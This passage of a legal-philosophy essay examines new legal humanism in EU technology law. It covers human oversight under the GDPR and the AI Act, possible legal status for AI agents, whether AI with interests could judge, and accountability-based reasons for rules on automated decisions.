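The history also shows the danger of making human worth depend on a quality such as education, faith or reason, because somebody can deny that a given group has it. It is safer to say that being human is enough by itself. That excludes no humans, but it seems to exclude everything else. Treating being human as sufficient for dignity, but not necessary, avoids this problem. Every human then counts, whatever their abilities, and it remains open whether anything else does.

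### The "new humans" of EU law

Another objection is that EU technology law is changing what "human" means. In human rights law, a human is someone with inherent worth whom the state must not mistreat. The GDPR's right to human intervention and the AI Act's oversight rules also use the word for people whose job is to control a machine. Some legal scholarship calls them "new humans". Their authority seems to come mainly from not being a machine, rather than from an office, as a judge's does, or a licence, as a doctor's does.

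The two roles can conflict, because the first human is an end, in Kant's sense, and the second is a means of protecting the first. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof and two colleagues, lists nine functions that the second may serve, from correcting errors to providing a "warm body" that mainly protects human jobs. If a hospital, in the name of human-centred AI, gives a radiologist forty seconds per scan so that somebody can take the blame, it is using her merely as a means.

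EU law also seems to assume that human involvement improves decisions. Someone who gets an automated refusal can often ask for a person to reconsider it, but someone refused by a hostile clerk has no matching right to ask for a machine, though she might well prefer one. She can appeal, but people can appeal automated decisions too.

A defender can answer that the law requires more than the presence of a human. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, and Italy's Law 132 reserves rulings to magistrates, not to humans in general. Finland lets public authorities automate only decisions that involve no case-by-case discretion, which ties the human role to work that needs such discretion. These rules are better than a bare right to "a human", but they make being human less important to the argument, because most humans don't qualify if the tenant needs someone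 competent, independent and free to disagree.

### Could the law recognise an AI agent?

Some humanists, such as the group European Digital Humanism, would give AI agents their own legal status under certain conditions. Whether this conflicts with new legal humanism depends on what the status does.

Legal status for an AI system might be limited to letting it act for someone else. If a roofer's purchasing software orders too many slates, the supplier wants to know that the order binds the roofer. The law can treat the software as his agent, much as Teubner suggests, without letting it own anything. This is compatible with keeping humans responsible and may even strengthen their responsibility, because the roofer can't escape the order by saying he never intended it. The conditions might include registering the system, insuring it and naming a person whom a court can question.

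A status that made the system liable *instead of* its owner would be very different, and would have the same faults as electronic personhood.

A third kind of status would protect the AI for its own sake. A legal person doesn't have to be a human or a company. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two people appointed to speak for it, one by the Crown and one by the Māori groups with interests in the river. But De Lucia thinks that personhood for AI would be a political mistake. He sees generative AI as an amplified version of the ideas that already dominate public language, a "faceless sovereign". Giving it rights, he thinks, would protect those ideas as if they were a vulnerable subject, at a time when they are crowding out what people say.

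That is a serious worry about a chatbot with a right to free speech, particularly since a few companies would decide what it said, but it doesn't apply to software that orders slates. It also wouldn't settle what people owe to a system that could suffer, because a being's pain matters even if the being is politically inconvenient. De Lucia says that AI is software that produces statistical inferences, and he regards the question of its sentience as unproductive for critical theory. He may be right that current systems feel nothing, but describing how they work doesn't prove it, just as describing a brain as cells that exchange signals doesn't prove that its owner feels nothing.

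### What if some AI systems had interests?

Something has interests if its life can go better or worse *for it*. If researchers found convincing evidence that some AI systems have interests, the principle that law exists for human persons would be too narrow. It arguably already is, because the law also protects animals. The EU's treaties describe animals as sentient beings, and Italy added their protection to its constitution in 2022. Torturing a dog is wrong even if nobody loves the dog, so it is strained for lawyers to argue that such laws really serve humans who care about animals.

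If AI systems had interests, the rule reserving judgment for humans would survive at first, because having interests gives a being a claim to protection but doesn't qualify it to judge. A dog's capacity to suffer, for example, is no reason to let it decide legal cases. A humanist could therefore support welfare rules for AI and still insist on human judges.

The two best arguments for human judges are that they answer for their reasons and that they live under the same law as the people they judge. Both rely on the judge having something to lose. A machine without interests can't meet either condition, but one that valued its reputation and that a court could punish might meet both. Defenders of the principle would then have to find another reason to exclude the machine, or accept that the principle doesn't depend on the judge being human.

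She could argue that such a machine might be biased in disputes between humans and machines. That is a good reason to keep it from judging them, but the same objection applies to human judges. If a court could order the deletion of an AI system, the human judge deciding the case would never face deletion.

### Two policies with one label

Even people who accept humanism need it to help them decide cases, and Buongiorno and Chiaramonte give a good example of how it can fail to do so. In a 2022 collection on digital humanism, the computer scientist Edward Lee calls for a "more human-centric approach" to technology. He thinks technology and its users evolve together in ways too complex for anyone to control. On Buongiorno and Chiaramonte's reading, he would rather educate the public than add rules, and he warns that more privacy regulation could backfire. But the Vienna Manifesto, printed in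 the same book, demands effective regulation.

Suppose a letting agency's app scores applicants for flats by tracking their spending. One policy teaches renters how the scores work and lets them choose another agency. The other forbids the tracking and requires a person to review each refusal. The first respects people's ability to look after themselves, and the second protects people who have no realistic alternative. Both policies are human-centred, but they conflict over whether the agency may track spending at all.

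Replacing "human-centred" with "dignity" doesn't solve the problem. Donadoni himself calls dignity "as evocative as it is at risk of indeterminacy". In 1995 France's highest administrative court allowed a mayor to ban dwarf-throwing, a nightclub attraction, because it violated human dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, the man customers threw, had joined the challenge to the ban. He later complained to the UN's Human Rights Committee that the ban had cost him his job and that dignity consists in having one, but he lost that case too.

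The usual reply is that most important legal words are vague. "Reasonable" is no clearer than "dignity", yet courts have made it workable by deciding thousands of cases. This is a fair defence of "dignity" in a constitution, where judges can develop its meaning and others can criticise them. It is less convincing for "human-centred" in a policy document or a recital, because a term that creates no duties gives courts little basis for developing its meaning.

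New legal humanism is also more specific than its name suggests. Applied to the app, its two claims require that a person make the decision and that someone be accountable for it, if refusing someone a home carries enough legal weight. But they don't settle whether the agency may track spending at all if a person makes the final decision. To answer that, a humanist needs the same arguments about privacy and bargaining power as anyone else.

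### The rules without humanism

Most of the practical rules could rest on accountability or on the rule of law, which roughly means that those with power must follow public rules and justify their actions before independent courts.

| Rule | A reason that doesn't rely on humanism |
|---|---|
| Keep records of what the tool did and test it for errors | Nobody can answer for a decision that nobody can reconstruct |
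| Make whoever controlled the risk compensate the victim | Otherwise they have less reason to reduce the risk |
| Give people reasons and a way to contest them | Power without challenge is arbitrary, whoever or whatever exercises it |
| Don't let a judge sign a draft unread | Her signature tells the tenant that she judged the case, which is false |
| Keep a human judge even if a machine would rule as well | Those who apply the law should live under it |

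Someone who rejects humanism could easily accept the first four reasons. They are also more useful in court, since a tenant can more easily prove that she got no explanation than that the court offended her humanity.

The rule of law requires judges to be independent, which also gives some support to the last rule. A ministry that controlled a country's only judging program could change every future eviction ruling with one update. To get the same result from human judges, it would have to persuade or replace thousands of them, and some would resign in public protest. This is a strong argument against a single program under government control, but it is weaker against several programs that independent courts run and test themselves, so it doesn't justify human judges in every possible system.

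The remaining claim is that those who judge under the law should be subject to it. This is an argument about equality more than about the special worth of humans, and Buongiorno and Chiaramonte could accept it without giving up their posthumanism.

Accountability requires some view of who matters, because people owe an account *to* someone. The tenant is owed reasons because losing her home matters to her and she is entitled to object. A humanist would agree, but it doesn't follow that only humans can matter in this way, or that a human has to write the ruling.
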